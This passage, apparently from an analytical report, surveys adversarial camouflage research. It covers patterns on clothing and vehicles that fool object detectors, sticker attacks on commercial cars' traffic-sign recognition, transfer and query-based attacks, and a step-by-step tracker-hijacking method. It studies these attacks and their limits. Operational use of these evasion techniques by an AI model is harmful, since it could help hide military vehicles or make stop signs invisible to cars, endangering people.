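The designer still has to guess the right range of conditions. Yan and colleagues trained their pattern for cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal. A drone 20 meters up would have to be at least 60 meters away to fall within that range, and one directly overhead would be well outside it.

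A pattern with a good average can also be easy to detect from one direction. Suppose two patterns are each viewed from ten directions. The first leaves the detector's confidence at 0.3 from every direction. The second lowers it to 0.1 from nine directions but leaves it at 0.9 from the tenth. The formula ranks the second pattern higher because its average is 0.18. But if the finder's threshold is 0.5, the first pattern never triggers a report, while the second will trigger one when a drone circles it.

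*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a camouflage pattern more often on the conditions in which it does badly. Across six detectors, this lowered the average accuracy score from 0.097 to 0.068, where lower is better for the hider. This is a modest gain for a pattern that already worked well in simulation.

### Clothing

In 2017, Brown and colleagues introduced the first adversarial patches, printed stickers that fooled image classifiers. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a printable patch in 2019 to hide the person carrying it from a detector. In 2020, Xu and colleagues put a pattern on a T-shirt and accounted for how the cloth deforms as the wearer moves. A small patch works only when it is visible to the camera, so later designers covered the whole outfit. By 2023, they were making these full-body patterns look like ordinary camouflage.

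*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds a camouflage print from small tiles, choosing both the shapes inside the tiles and where each tile goes. In simulation, clothing designed with full knowledge of the YOLOv5 detector hid its wearer 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a random camouflage print.

The 2019 patch had a success rate of only 12.6% in the same test, no better than random camouflage. Repeating the patch over the whole outfit raised the rate to 62.1%. Much of the progress since 2019 may therefore have come from covering more of the body.

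The simulated results by distance show how quickly the advantage shrinks:

| Distance | Hidden by the computed pattern | Hidden by random camouflage | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 70 |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 63 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 42 |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 29 |

Distance blurs the pattern, which helps the finder, but it also makes the person smaller in the image and harder to detect in any clothes. At 9 meters, random camouflage would have achieved about half of the computed pattern's success.

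The team also had the clothing made and filmed people wearing it indoors and outdoors. The printed outfit evaded detection more than 90% of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that a computed pattern can work on real cloth worn by a moving person, from most angles. The evidence on distance is weaker because the figures in the table are simulated.

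A test with a printed patch suggests that the loss of effect with distance also occurs in the physical world. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) photographed the patch 540 times with an iPhone. The detector's accuracy score rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 meters, and stronger light also weakened the patch. Two existing programs that find and neutralize patches essentially eliminated this one's effect, while a third tended to mistake people for patches. The patch's designer may not have planned for these programs, so a patch designed to evade them might still work.

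Success also depends heavily on the detector. The pattern that Yan and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN hid people from that detector 93% of the time in simulation, from YOLOv8 66% of the time and from YOLOv3 only 40%. A version computed on YOLOv8 hid them from the closely related YOLOv9 14% of the time. Yan and colleagues printed the Faster R-CNN pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, filmed the wearer from a drone, and report that the pattern remained effective as the wearer's pose, the angle and the distance changed.

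### Vehicles, mostly toy ones

Wrapping a full-size car for every experiment is expensive, so researchers often use scale models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test with a 3D-printed car 18 centimeters long, placed in front of photographs projected onto a whiteboard. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66–73% on a 1:18 scale model, lower than in simulation, and attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

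Lou and colleagues ran one of the more careful comparisons. They printed their own pattern and several rival ones as stickers, put them on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5, and took about 1,200 photographs of each from 20 to 50 centimeters away. For a real car, that would correspond to about 5 to 12 meters. The detector was YOLOv3, released in 2018, and the designers had full knowledge of it. Here are its accuracy scores, where lower is better for the hider:

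| Pattern | Simulated car | Toy car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DTA (2022) | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| GRAC (2025) | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| GCAC (2025) | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025) | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| R-PGA (2026) | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the simulation included fog, darkness and views from straight above, which made even the plain car hard to detect. The rankings are more useful, and they differ enough between the columns that simulation is a poor guide to which pattern to paint on a truck. Four patterns scored similarly in simulation, between 0.11 and 0.19. On the toy car, they ranged from 0.33 to 0.63, and the one with the worst simulated score of the four did best.

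Even the best pattern left the detector with a score of 0.28 on the toy. The pattern was also much less effective against two newer detectors, which were trained on much more data and which Lou and colleagues tested only in simulation. DINO's score fell from 0.90 to 0.74, and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. The pattern had been computed on YOLOv3, so one designed for DINO or GLIP might work better against them. But a hider who has only an old detector to practice on shouldn't expect the result in the bottom row of the table against a newer one.

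Patterns can also fail because of what they leave uncovered. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) cut a simulated car's average detection score from 90% to 2%, but the score at ground level was still 12.5%, which they attributed to the bare tires. Their printed pattern on a 1:24 model also did worse than the simulated one. The Russian crews who painted their trucks in stripes in 2026 painted the tires too.

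*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that real-world tests of patches have usually been limited and qualitative. Tests on toy cars give quantitative results, but under much easier conditions than a military truck would face. A toy car in good light has no mud, dents or canvas, and there is almost no air between it and the camera.

### Real vehicles from above

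Woo and Lee report results for real cars. The printed patches were either about 1.2 by 0.8 meters and placed on the roof, or strips 3.2 meters long placed around the car. The cameras were about 40 meters up for tests in a side street and 60 meters up for tests in a car park. The table of outdoor results cites an earlier work, so the measurements may not be new. The patches' designers again had full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead pictures of cars.

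In simulation, the strips lowered the detector's confidence most, by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better than the strips. On the side street, it cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of the normal level, while the strips cut it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. In one sunny test at the car park, however, the roof patch only cut confidence to 75% of normal.

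Whether the roof patch hides the car depends on the finder's threshold. On the side street, a car that normally scores 0.9 would score between 0.18 and 0.31 with the patch, so the detector would miss it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.1.

Some of the effect also comes simply from covering most of the roof with something colorful. In the simulated tests, a roof patch with a random pattern cut the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 20%, and the computed pattern cut it to 6%. The random pattern therefore achieved about 70% of the computed pattern's reduction.

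A RAND test by Zhang and colleagues is less encouraging for hiders. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert while a professional drone photographer filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 meters). They fixed patches to the Jeep and, in some runs, laid patches on the ground along its route.

The team trained three detectors on different collections of overhead images and computed the patches with complete knowledge of all three. When they added the patches digitally to existing pictures, detection rates fell to nearly zero. In the real footage, the patches had some effect at low heights but none above roughly 100 feet (30 meters), where the camera could no longer clearly resolve the pattern.

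Even at 100 feet, the detectors still found the Jeep in the example frames, though they detected it as two separate objects. This could matter to software that counts or measures vehicles, but a finder looking for a Jeep in the desert would still know where to look.

None of the three detectors had a category for Jeeps, two had not been trained for desert scenes, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. Without patches, all three still located it in most frames. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the patches' effect with example frames but give no success rates, so the test is better evidence of when the effect disappeared than of how strong it was.

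The 100-foot limit depends on the lens and the size of the pattern, since a longer lens or a larger pattern puts more pixels on the patch and lets it work from farther away. Woo and Lee report an effect from 40 and 60 meters, beyond the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. Zhang and colleagues calculate that hiding something from an aircraft 250 kilometers away could take a patch at least the size of a football field. They also considered it infeasible to paint such patterns on a moving vehicle. The Russian trucks show that crews will repaint a whole vehicle if they are worried enough, and the full-vehicle designs of 2026 are much larger than RAND's patches. Nobody has published a comparable drone test of those designs on a full-size truck.

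A finder can't defeat every pattern by flying higher, because the vehicle also becomes harder to recognize. Camouflage works best when the finder is close enough for its camera to capture the pattern clearly. A street camera or an attack drone in its final dive may be that close. A satellite whose pixels each cover half a meter of ground can't resolve patterns finer than that, though it can still record large stripes or an altered outline.

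### Signs that commercial cars should have missed

All the tests so far used detectors that the researchers had downloaded or trained. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on cars that people can buy. Many new cars use a camera to read traffic signs and show them on the dashboard. The hider is someone who puts stickers on a sign so that the car won't report it.

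The team borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They named five candidates, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but had agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both, so there were five functions to attack.

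They chose three attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), because these had already worked in physical tests on detectors other than the ones they were computed on. They computed each attack on two public models, which gave six altered versions of each sign and 30 combinations to test. None of the attacks' code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers with advice from the original researchers. On public models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better.

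The researchers drove each car toward each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons. The cars recognized every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations of car and sign, they also recognized the altered sign every time. The attacks had an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

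The two successful attacks each hid the stop sign in all three runs from the car that could read both kinds of sign. One was RP2, which had a success rate of only 18.9% on unfamiliar models in its original paper. FTE had the best original record, at 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all 10 of its combinations here.

A low average therefore doesn't mean that every product is safe. An attacker targeting that one model would have a sticker that hid a stop sign every time, at least at 5 miles per hour in bright sun. But the attacker could not have learned from the published success rates which sticker to use or which car to use it on.

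### How a car's memory defeats a sticker

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory. To check, they put a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run. These cars seemed to store a sign's location until they had passed it.

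With this kind of memory, a hider has to fool the detector throughout the approach. If the sign registers once, the sticker has failed. Most earlier papers instead averaged success over the whole approach. Wang and colleagues proposed a score that takes memory into account:

success with memory = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

Each *f* is the attack's success rate on one stretch of road, where a stretch is the distance the car covers in the time it needs to register a sign. An attack that works 90%, 90% and 10% of the time on three stretches has an average success rate of 63%, but its chance of hiding the sign on all three is about 8%.

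They printed the three attacks, measured them outdoors against the public detectors they were designed for, and calculated both scores for typical speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour:

| Attack | Average success | Success on the worst 5 meters | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

FTE's final score can be higher than its score on its worst stretch of road because a car at these speeds may travel more than five meters before it registers a sign. Two attacks that seemed to work about half the time would almost never have hidden a sign from a car that remembers signs it has detected, even though their designer knew everything about the detector. SIB kept about half of its success because it didn't do very badly on any stretch.

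Memory probably doesn't fully explain why the commercial cars did so well. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Something else about these systems, perhaps their training data, must have protected some of them, but Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect the systems to find out.

The slow driving also made the test harder for the attacker. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters at 5 miles per hour, but about three seconds at 35, so the slower car has more chances to register the sign. Stickers that failed on the garage roof might sometimes work in traffic. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of US cars with sign recognition, but this assumes that every car a brand sells works like the one they tested.

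Although memory makes signs harder to hide, it makes them easier to fake, because the system has to detect a false sign only once. SIB, an attack that can do either, had a calculated success rate against unfamiliar detectors of 12% for hiding a stop sign and 64% for making a false one appear. The team didn't test false signs on the commercial cars.

### Shirts and car wraps against street cameras

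In 2026, Bill Swearingen demonstrated a car wrap and the artist Simon Weckert a shirt, both intended to fool street cameras. How much such a demonstration can prove depends on the software that analyzes the picture. Hiding from a free detector on a laptop is quite achievable at close range, as the clothing experiments show. But a city's cameras may run a different detector that the designer has never been able to test, and a pattern can do badly against such a detector, as the results from commercial cars show.

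The software may also rely on something that the pattern doesn't cover. A license-plate reader needs only the plate, so a wrap on the doors and hood would stop it only if the system had to find the car first. A patterned shirt can keep a person-detector from reporting its wearer, but it leaves the face exposed to programs that search for faces directly. The police can also keep the video and run a newer detector on it a year later, and the wearer can't change the pattern in the recording.

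A convincing test would send the same car past an installed camera many times, with and without the wrap, by day and at night, and compare what the operator's system recorded.

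## Which side knows more about the other?

Someone who wears a patterned shirt past a police camera usually doesn't know which detector the police run, and the police don't know that anyone has designed a shirt to fool it. The argument that AI favors finders depends on the hider not knowing the detector, while the argument that AI favors hiders depends on the finder not knowing the truth about what is hidden, as an army knows about its own forces and its enemy doesn't.

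How much each kind of ignorance matters depends on the trick:

| Trick | What the hider must know about its own forces | What it must know about the finder |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in a tunnel | When the crew has to come out | Almost nothing |
| Moving between satellite passes | How long each move takes | The satellites' orbits |
| Disguising an army truck as a dump truck | Which trucks can pass as civilian | Which vehicles the finder is unwilling to attack |
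| Setting out decoys | How the real thing looks to each sensor | Which sensors the finder has |
| Painting on a computed pattern | The vehicle's shape | The detector, or one that behaves like it, and the camera's likely distance |

Only the computed pattern depends much on how the detector works inside. Keeping the detector secret therefore gives a finder little protection against the older tricks, which have also worked better in the field.

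### How much secrecy protected a small classifier

Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured what an attacker gains from each piece of knowledge. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 until it classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Then they attacked it five times with the quick one-step method, giving the attacker different information each time. An attacker who lacked the classifier's weights had to train a stand-in and use it to compute the changes to the pictures.

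| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Keeping everything secret lowered the classifier's error rate by 10 points, but it was still wrong more than four times in five. The attacker who knew only the training data had used a stand-in with half as many hidden layers as the real classifier, which made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the last attack with a stand-in trained on heavily blurred pictures, to imitate a hider with different cameras, the error rate fell by another two points.

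There are good reasons not to expect the same result from a military detector. With 10 categories, random guessing is right 10% of the time, and even the attacker who knew least had pushed the classifier's accuracy close to that level, so extra knowledge could add little. The attacker could also edit every pixel, which someone hiding a truck cannot do. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and much alike, so it is easy to train a substitute model on them. A hider imitating a real detector has to guess its sensor, its usual height and the sharpness of its images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that patches trained on low-resolution pictures usually do poorly in high-resolution driving scenes, which suggests that such guesses matter more outside a toy test.

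Zhang and colleagues still advise the military to protect its training data and designs, partly because a hider without the data has to bear the cost of collecting and labeling its own.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

The truck model from earlier shows how transfer works. A hider who knew every weight could lower a truck's score from 1 to −1.

Now suppose the hider has a stand-in whose weights have the same sign as the real ones for a share *q* of the values. Changes to those values lower the real score, and changes to the rest raise it:

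fall in score = 2 × [*q* − (1 − *q*)] = 2 × (2*q* − 1)

The truck escapes detection if the score falls by more than 1, which requires *q* to be above 75%. A stand-in that agrees on 70% of the values lowers the score by 0.8, so the detector still reports the truck. If the hider doubles the size of the changes, the same stand-in lowers the score by 1.6 and the truck escapes. Large changes can make up for poor knowledge, which may be part of why the attacker's ignorance made so little difference in the RAND test.

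Using several stand-ins can also make up for the inaccuracy of any one of them. If three stand-ins each agree with the real model on 70% of the values, and their mistakes are independent, their majority agrees with it on about 78%. That is enough to hide the truck without larger changes. Real stand-ins share some mistakes, so the gain is smaller, but the method works. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches computed jointly on two detectors substantially reduced the accuracy of other detectors.

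Models agree this much because developers train them on similar pictures and build them in similar ways. Agreement is greatest within a family of designs. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches meant to hide pedestrians from street cameras. A patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time against the older YOLOv2. Patches computed on YOLO detectors succeeded only 4–30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, a different design that first proposes regions that might contain something and then labels them.

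Patches can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Patches computed on D-DETR, a third type of detector, fooled the YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, but YOLO patches fooled D-DETR only 16–62% of the time. Findings also differ on Faster R-CNN. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches transferred well between it and YOLO in both directions. Transfer evidently depends on how the designer computes the patch as well as on the two detectors, so a hider who can't test against the real detector can't be sure a patch will work. The stickers that failed on most commercial cars, for example, had transferred well in their designers' own tests.

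### When many finders use the same detector

A hider takes less of a risk if the finder has started from a public model. Fraunhofer researchers computed the splinter patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* on a single small detector, YOLOv10b, using weights that anyone can download. They then tried the patterns on other detectors from YOLO versions 9 to 12. Compared with random patterns in the same colors, the computed ones lowered the accuracy score by 0.37 on average, with drops ranging from 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the detector. All the detectors were trained on the same public photographs, and the people they had to find were computer-generated, so this is close to the best case for patterns transferring between detectors.

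Many companies build on public YOLO models because training a detector from scratch takes a lot of data. When a company trains one further on its own images, the model comes to differ from the public version, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

Finders may also come to share battlefield data. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to a labeled library for defense contractors, according to a Ukrainian article that cites DefenseScoop (Sizov, 2026, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*). Real footage should improve each contractor's detector, but detectors trained on the same footage may share blind spots, so a pattern that beats one could beat several.

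### Captured drones

An attack drone carries its detector into enemy territory, and some drones come down without exploding. Ukraine used 10,000 Hornets in three months. If just one in 100 had landed intact, Russia would have had 100 to study.

Ukraine has already learned much from Russian wreckage. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation, which found that the drone had chosen its final target without an operator. The data on its computer, an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars, was not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code listing the kinds of objects it would attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided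 Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted.

Russia now says it has done something similar. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone developer, told the news agency TASS that engineers had broken into the Hornet's computer and made it fly "in its sleep". Mironov (2026) reports in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, on the state channel's website, that they ran the computer in a simulation, having it find and destroy targets, until they understood how it worked. Kuzyakin offered no proof and has an interest in making the Hornet look beatable, but the method is plausible and would be very useful to a hider.

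What a hider learns depends on what it gets out of the computer:

- **The list of targets** shows which vehicles to avoid using. Kuzyakin said in October that the Hornet flies along a road and searches for the types of object in its database, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). An army that found no passenger cars on the list could move its fuel in passenger cars.
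- **A working copy** lets the hider show it thousands of pictures of painted trucks and see which ones it misses. Even without understanding the model, the hider can throw out bad designs before anyone opens a can of paint.
- **The weights** allow a white-box attack.

The finder can change the software after a capture, but this may not help much, because the old detector and its replacement belong to the same family, and adversarial patches transfer best within a family. One capture can also expose more than one weapon. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that AI guidance can move from one type of drone or missile to another.

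Finders who search satellite pictures face much less risk of hiders getting their detector, because it can stay in a guarded data center rather than on equipment that could be lost in the field. A spy could still steal it.

### What it costs to keep a detector secret

Encrypting a drone's computer is an obvious precaution. Zhang and colleagues tested two others, and both made the classifier worse.

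One defense was to keep models in reserve. The finder splits its training data into, say, three parts and trains a separate model on each. It uses one model, and if the enemy steals it, the finder switches to another that the enemy hasn't seen. But each model learns from only a third of the data. When the attacker knew nothing about the model, a classifier trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while the three trained on part of it kept 10–12%.

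These figures allow a rough estimate of when the reserve is worth having. A single classifier keeps 18% accuracy if its secrets are safe and 8% if they aren't, so with a probability *p* of theft it keeps 18 − 10*p* percent on average. That falls below 10–12% only when *p* is more than 60–80%. Theft may be that likely for a drone that crashes behind enemy lines every day. The estimate assumes that the finder discovers the theft and switches immediately. All of these accuracies are close to guessing, though, so none of the options would have been much of a defense.

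The other precaution was to scramble each picture before the classifier saw it, for example by shuffling its pixels in a secret order. A hider who doesn't know the order can't build a good stand-in, and the attacks became much less effective. But shuffling also cut the classifier's accuracy by 20 percent, because image networks recognize things partly from patterns among neighboring pixels, and shuffling breaks those up. A hider could also find the secret order in a captured drone.

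Keeping a detector secret may help finders more when the detector is already hard to fool. *PBCAT* trained detectors to withstand patches, and they resisted transferred attacks better than white-box attacks. Two patch attacks computed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN had almost no effect on the toughened version. A hider without access to such a detector would have trouble finding a good stand-in, at least until toughened detectors are as easy to download as ordinary ones.

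### Learning by trial and error

A hider who can query the detector, meaning submit pictures and see the scores, doesn't need its weights. It can estimate which way to change a pattern *T* by trying small random changes:

gradient ≈ average of *u* × [*s*(*T* + σ*u*) − *s*(*T* − σ*u*)] ÷ 2σ

Here *u* is a random change, σ is a small number that sets its size and *s* is the detector's score for the target. If adding *u* raises the score and subtracting it lowers the score, the hider moves the pattern away from *u*. Testing each random change takes two queries.

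*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) uses this idea with a fixed limit on queries. The attack chooses where to put a patch by favoring places that have worked so far while still trying others, improves the pattern with random changes, and enlarges the patch depending on its progress. It strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and substantially impaired a newer type of detector. In a small trial, printed patches also caused repeated errors.

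Suppose a hider needs 10,000 queries. A captured drone's computer that handles 30 pictures a second can process them in less than six minutes. If each query means painting a truck and sending it down a road, one a day, they take 27 years. The hider also learns only whether the truck came back each time, not what score the detector gave it.

An army learns slowly even from the losses of a whole fleet. In the earlier made-up example, a green truck had a 2% chance of being hit each day and a freshly striped one had a 1% chance. An army that kept 50 of each on the road would need about 46 days for an 80% chance of telling this difference from luck at the usual 5% significance level. In two weeks, it would lose about 14 green trucks and seven striped ones, a difference that could easily be a coincidence. If the finder retrains within those two weeks, the army will never find out that its stripes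 worked.

Some hiders can quickly learn whether they have fooled a detector. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture can see whether it stays up, and someone who buys a car can repeatedly test stickers in front of its camera. Commercial detectors are therefore easier to study than military ones, unless hiders recover a military detector from a crashed aircraft.

### What the finder never hears about

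A detector's output doesn't show which objects it missed, so the finder has to search for them. Suppose a detector searching 100,000 satellite tiles overlooks five of the 10 launchers there. An analyst who checks 1,000 of the unflagged tiles at random has about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. The analyst would have to check about 13,000 tiles for a 50% chance.

If engineers retrain a detector by adding only pictures it has flagged, the trucks it missed never get into the training data, and the new version will probably miss them too. An army might still suspect that its detector is missing trucks if enemy guns keep firing along a road where its drones report no supply trucks. It can also paint its own trucks in patterns it suspects the enemy of using and count how many the detector misses, but this tests only the disguises it has thought of.

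A video link helps more. Lenta.ru reports Kuzyakin's remark that Ukraine puts Starlink satellite terminals on Hornets to "peek" at their work. If so, Ukrainian engineers can look for trucks that the software missed and retrain it on those pictures. The Molniya drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator. That protects a drone from jamming, but its designers get no pictures back. When one of these drones ignores a target or picks the wrong one, the people who examine the wreckage may know more about the mistake than its designers do.

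## Do repeated looks and several sensors expose what one image misses?

A camera filming at 30 frames a second gives a detector 300 chances to find a truck in ten seconds. Researchers measure most adversarial patterns on single images, so the published success rates leave out this advantage. They also leave out the finder's other sensors, such as radar and thermal cameras, which don't record paint color. For both reasons, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that fooling a detector in one frame may have little effect on a real surveillance system.

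### Every look or any look

Suppose a disguise hides a truck in a share *s* of frames, and the result in one frame has no bearing on the next. To stay hidden for *n* frames, the truck has to escape detection in every one of them, so the chances multiply:

chance of staying hidden = *s*ⁿ

A hider who wants to plant a fake object has an easier task if the finder's system keeps anything it has detected once, as some cars do with traffic signs. If the fake works in a share *a* of frames, it fails in all of them with a chance of (1 − *a*)ⁿ. Otherwise it works at least once:

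chance of planting a fake = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

Over 300 frames, or ten seconds of video, a disguise that works in 99% of frames (*s* = 0.99) has only about a 5% chance of working in every frame. A fake that works in 1% of frames (*a* = 0.01) has about a 95% chance of working in at least one.

Zhang and colleagues made the same argument for finders in their RAND study. If a pattern hides a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, the detector finds it on average once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. They considered these detections enough for a "clever processing algorithm" to track the vehicle accurately.

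How sophisticated the algorithm has to be depends on how often the detector raises false alarms. If the detector reports a parked vehicle in 1% of frames, and reports a vehicle at any given empty spot just as often, no amount of video will distinguish the two. But if it reports the real vehicle in 5% of frames, ten seconds of video (300 frames) will contain about 15 reports of the vehicle and three at any given empty spot. Software that flags any place with at least eight reports would find the vehicle about 98% of the time and raise a false alarm at about 1% of empty spots. Video can therefore make a very poor detector useful, provided it still reports the disguised vehicle somewhat more often than it reports a vehicle at an empty spot. A moving vehicle is harder to find because the software has to work out which reports lie along a single path.

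### How long a tracker waits

Many systems use a simpler rule in their tracker, the software that links detections from successive frames into one moving object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes settings that earlier researchers recommended for video at 30 frames per second. The tracker starts following an object after the detector has found it in six consecutive frames, which filters out occasional false alarms. It drops the object after 60 frames without a detection, so that a few misses don't matter.

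If something happens in each frame with chance *q*, the average wait until it happens in *r* frames in a row is:

(1 − *q*^*r*) ÷ [(1 − *q*) × *q*^*r*] frames

This gives the following waits for a vehicle in a disguise, again assuming that frames are independent:

| Frames in which the disguise works | Average wait until the tracker starts following | Average wait until the tracker drops a vehicle it is following |
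|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 seconds | billions of years |
| 80% | 11 minutes | 30 hours |
| 90% | 10 hours | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 3 seconds |

Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack meant only to hide an object from such a tracker would have to succeed in more than 98% of frames, which no attack at the time could do. The table suggests that a somewhat lower rate might be enough if the hider can wait a few minutes. It also shows that RAND's one detection every 3.3 seconds would be useless to this tracker, because the detector would almost never find the vehicle six times in a row. A tracker that started from a single detection would follow the vehicle, but also every false alarm.

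### Frames that fail together

All these figures assume independent frames, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. Real frames aren't independent, because two pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), adversarial patches made three driving models fail for 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row on average. One of the models processes each frame separately, and its failures still lasted more than six frames, presumably because successive frames looked alike. The paper concludes that filtering over time is ineffective. That seems too strong, since a run of seven frames would defeat a filter that covers five frames but not one that covers a minute.

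Suppose detections and misses come in blocks of ten frames. Ten seconds of video then contains 30 independent looks instead of 300, and a disguise that works 99% of the time has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of hiding the vehicle throughout, up from 5%. The detector still finds the vehicle in 1% of frames, but the average wait grows from 3.3 seconds to about 33. But clustering also helps the finder, because each detection now lasts ten frames, long enough for the standard tracker to start following the vehicle. The finder would get a short track about twice a minute.

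Hiders can design for long runs of misses. *AdvSerial* computed a clothing pattern by penalizing each detection more heavily the longer the wearer had just gone undetected. At a simulated road junction with the camera 4.5 meters up, the YOLOv2 detector's longest unbroken run of misses had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29. The maximum is roughly a second of video, and a tracker that waits 60 frames before dropping a missed target would not have dropped the wearer.

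The pattern did better against some trackers than others:

| Tracker | Attack success, ordinary clothes | Attack success, *AdvSerial* pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.7% | 56.7% |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 89.5% |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 29.2% |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 6.2% |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack need a detector to supply boxes in each frame. QDTrack also compares how objects look from frame to frame, which partly makes up for missing boxes. SiamRPN++ uses no detector. It takes a picture of the target and searches each new frame for the region that looks most similar, which an odd pattern does not prevent. However, the finder must first find the target by some other means.

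Viewing angle causes longer runs of misses than similarity between frames does. In outdoor tests with real clothing, the *AdvSerial* patterns worked against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 from most directions, but almost never from a few sectors behind the wearer. Someone who stands facing the camera could stay hidden for an hour and then be detected on turning around. Walking instead of standing still also raised YOLOv5's detection rate from 9% to 36% of frames, because moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and reveal the shape of a body.

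In other tests, success also depended on where the camera was. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports 20 trials of a printed patch at each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best head-on and from 1 to 1.5 meters away. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes tests of patches fixed to a cut-out figure. These patches tended to become less effective as the camera moved away, but they still had some effect even at extreme angles.

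A finder therefore gains more from varied looks than from many similar ones. Two cameras at right angles may help more than 300 frames from one, and a drone that circles a vehicle gets many different views. Zhang and colleagues also recommend enlarging and shrinking each image and running separate models at each size, since a pattern may work only at some scales. This takes few resources, but designers can now compute patterns for a range of scales, and the resized copies all come from the same camera in the same weather.

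Weather can affect thousands of frames in the same way. In simulations for *AdvSerial*, a detector missed a person in ordinary clothes 6% of the time on a sunny day and 31% on a clear night. When the person wore the pattern computed on YOLOv2, the detector missed them 42% of the time on the sunny day and 79% on the clear night.

### Confusing the tracker

A hider can also attack the tracker's memory of which object is which. Jia and colleagues devised the first attack of this kind against a tracker that follows several objects. It uses a patch on the back of a car and works in four steps:

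1. The patch makes the detector lose the car's true box and draw a similar one slightly to the side.
2. The tracker matches the false box to the car and calculates that the car is moving sideways.
3. In the next frame, the detector finds the car correctly, but the tracker has predicted a different position and may not match the two.
4. The old track drifts away for up to two seconds. The tracker ignores the real car until the detector has found it six times.

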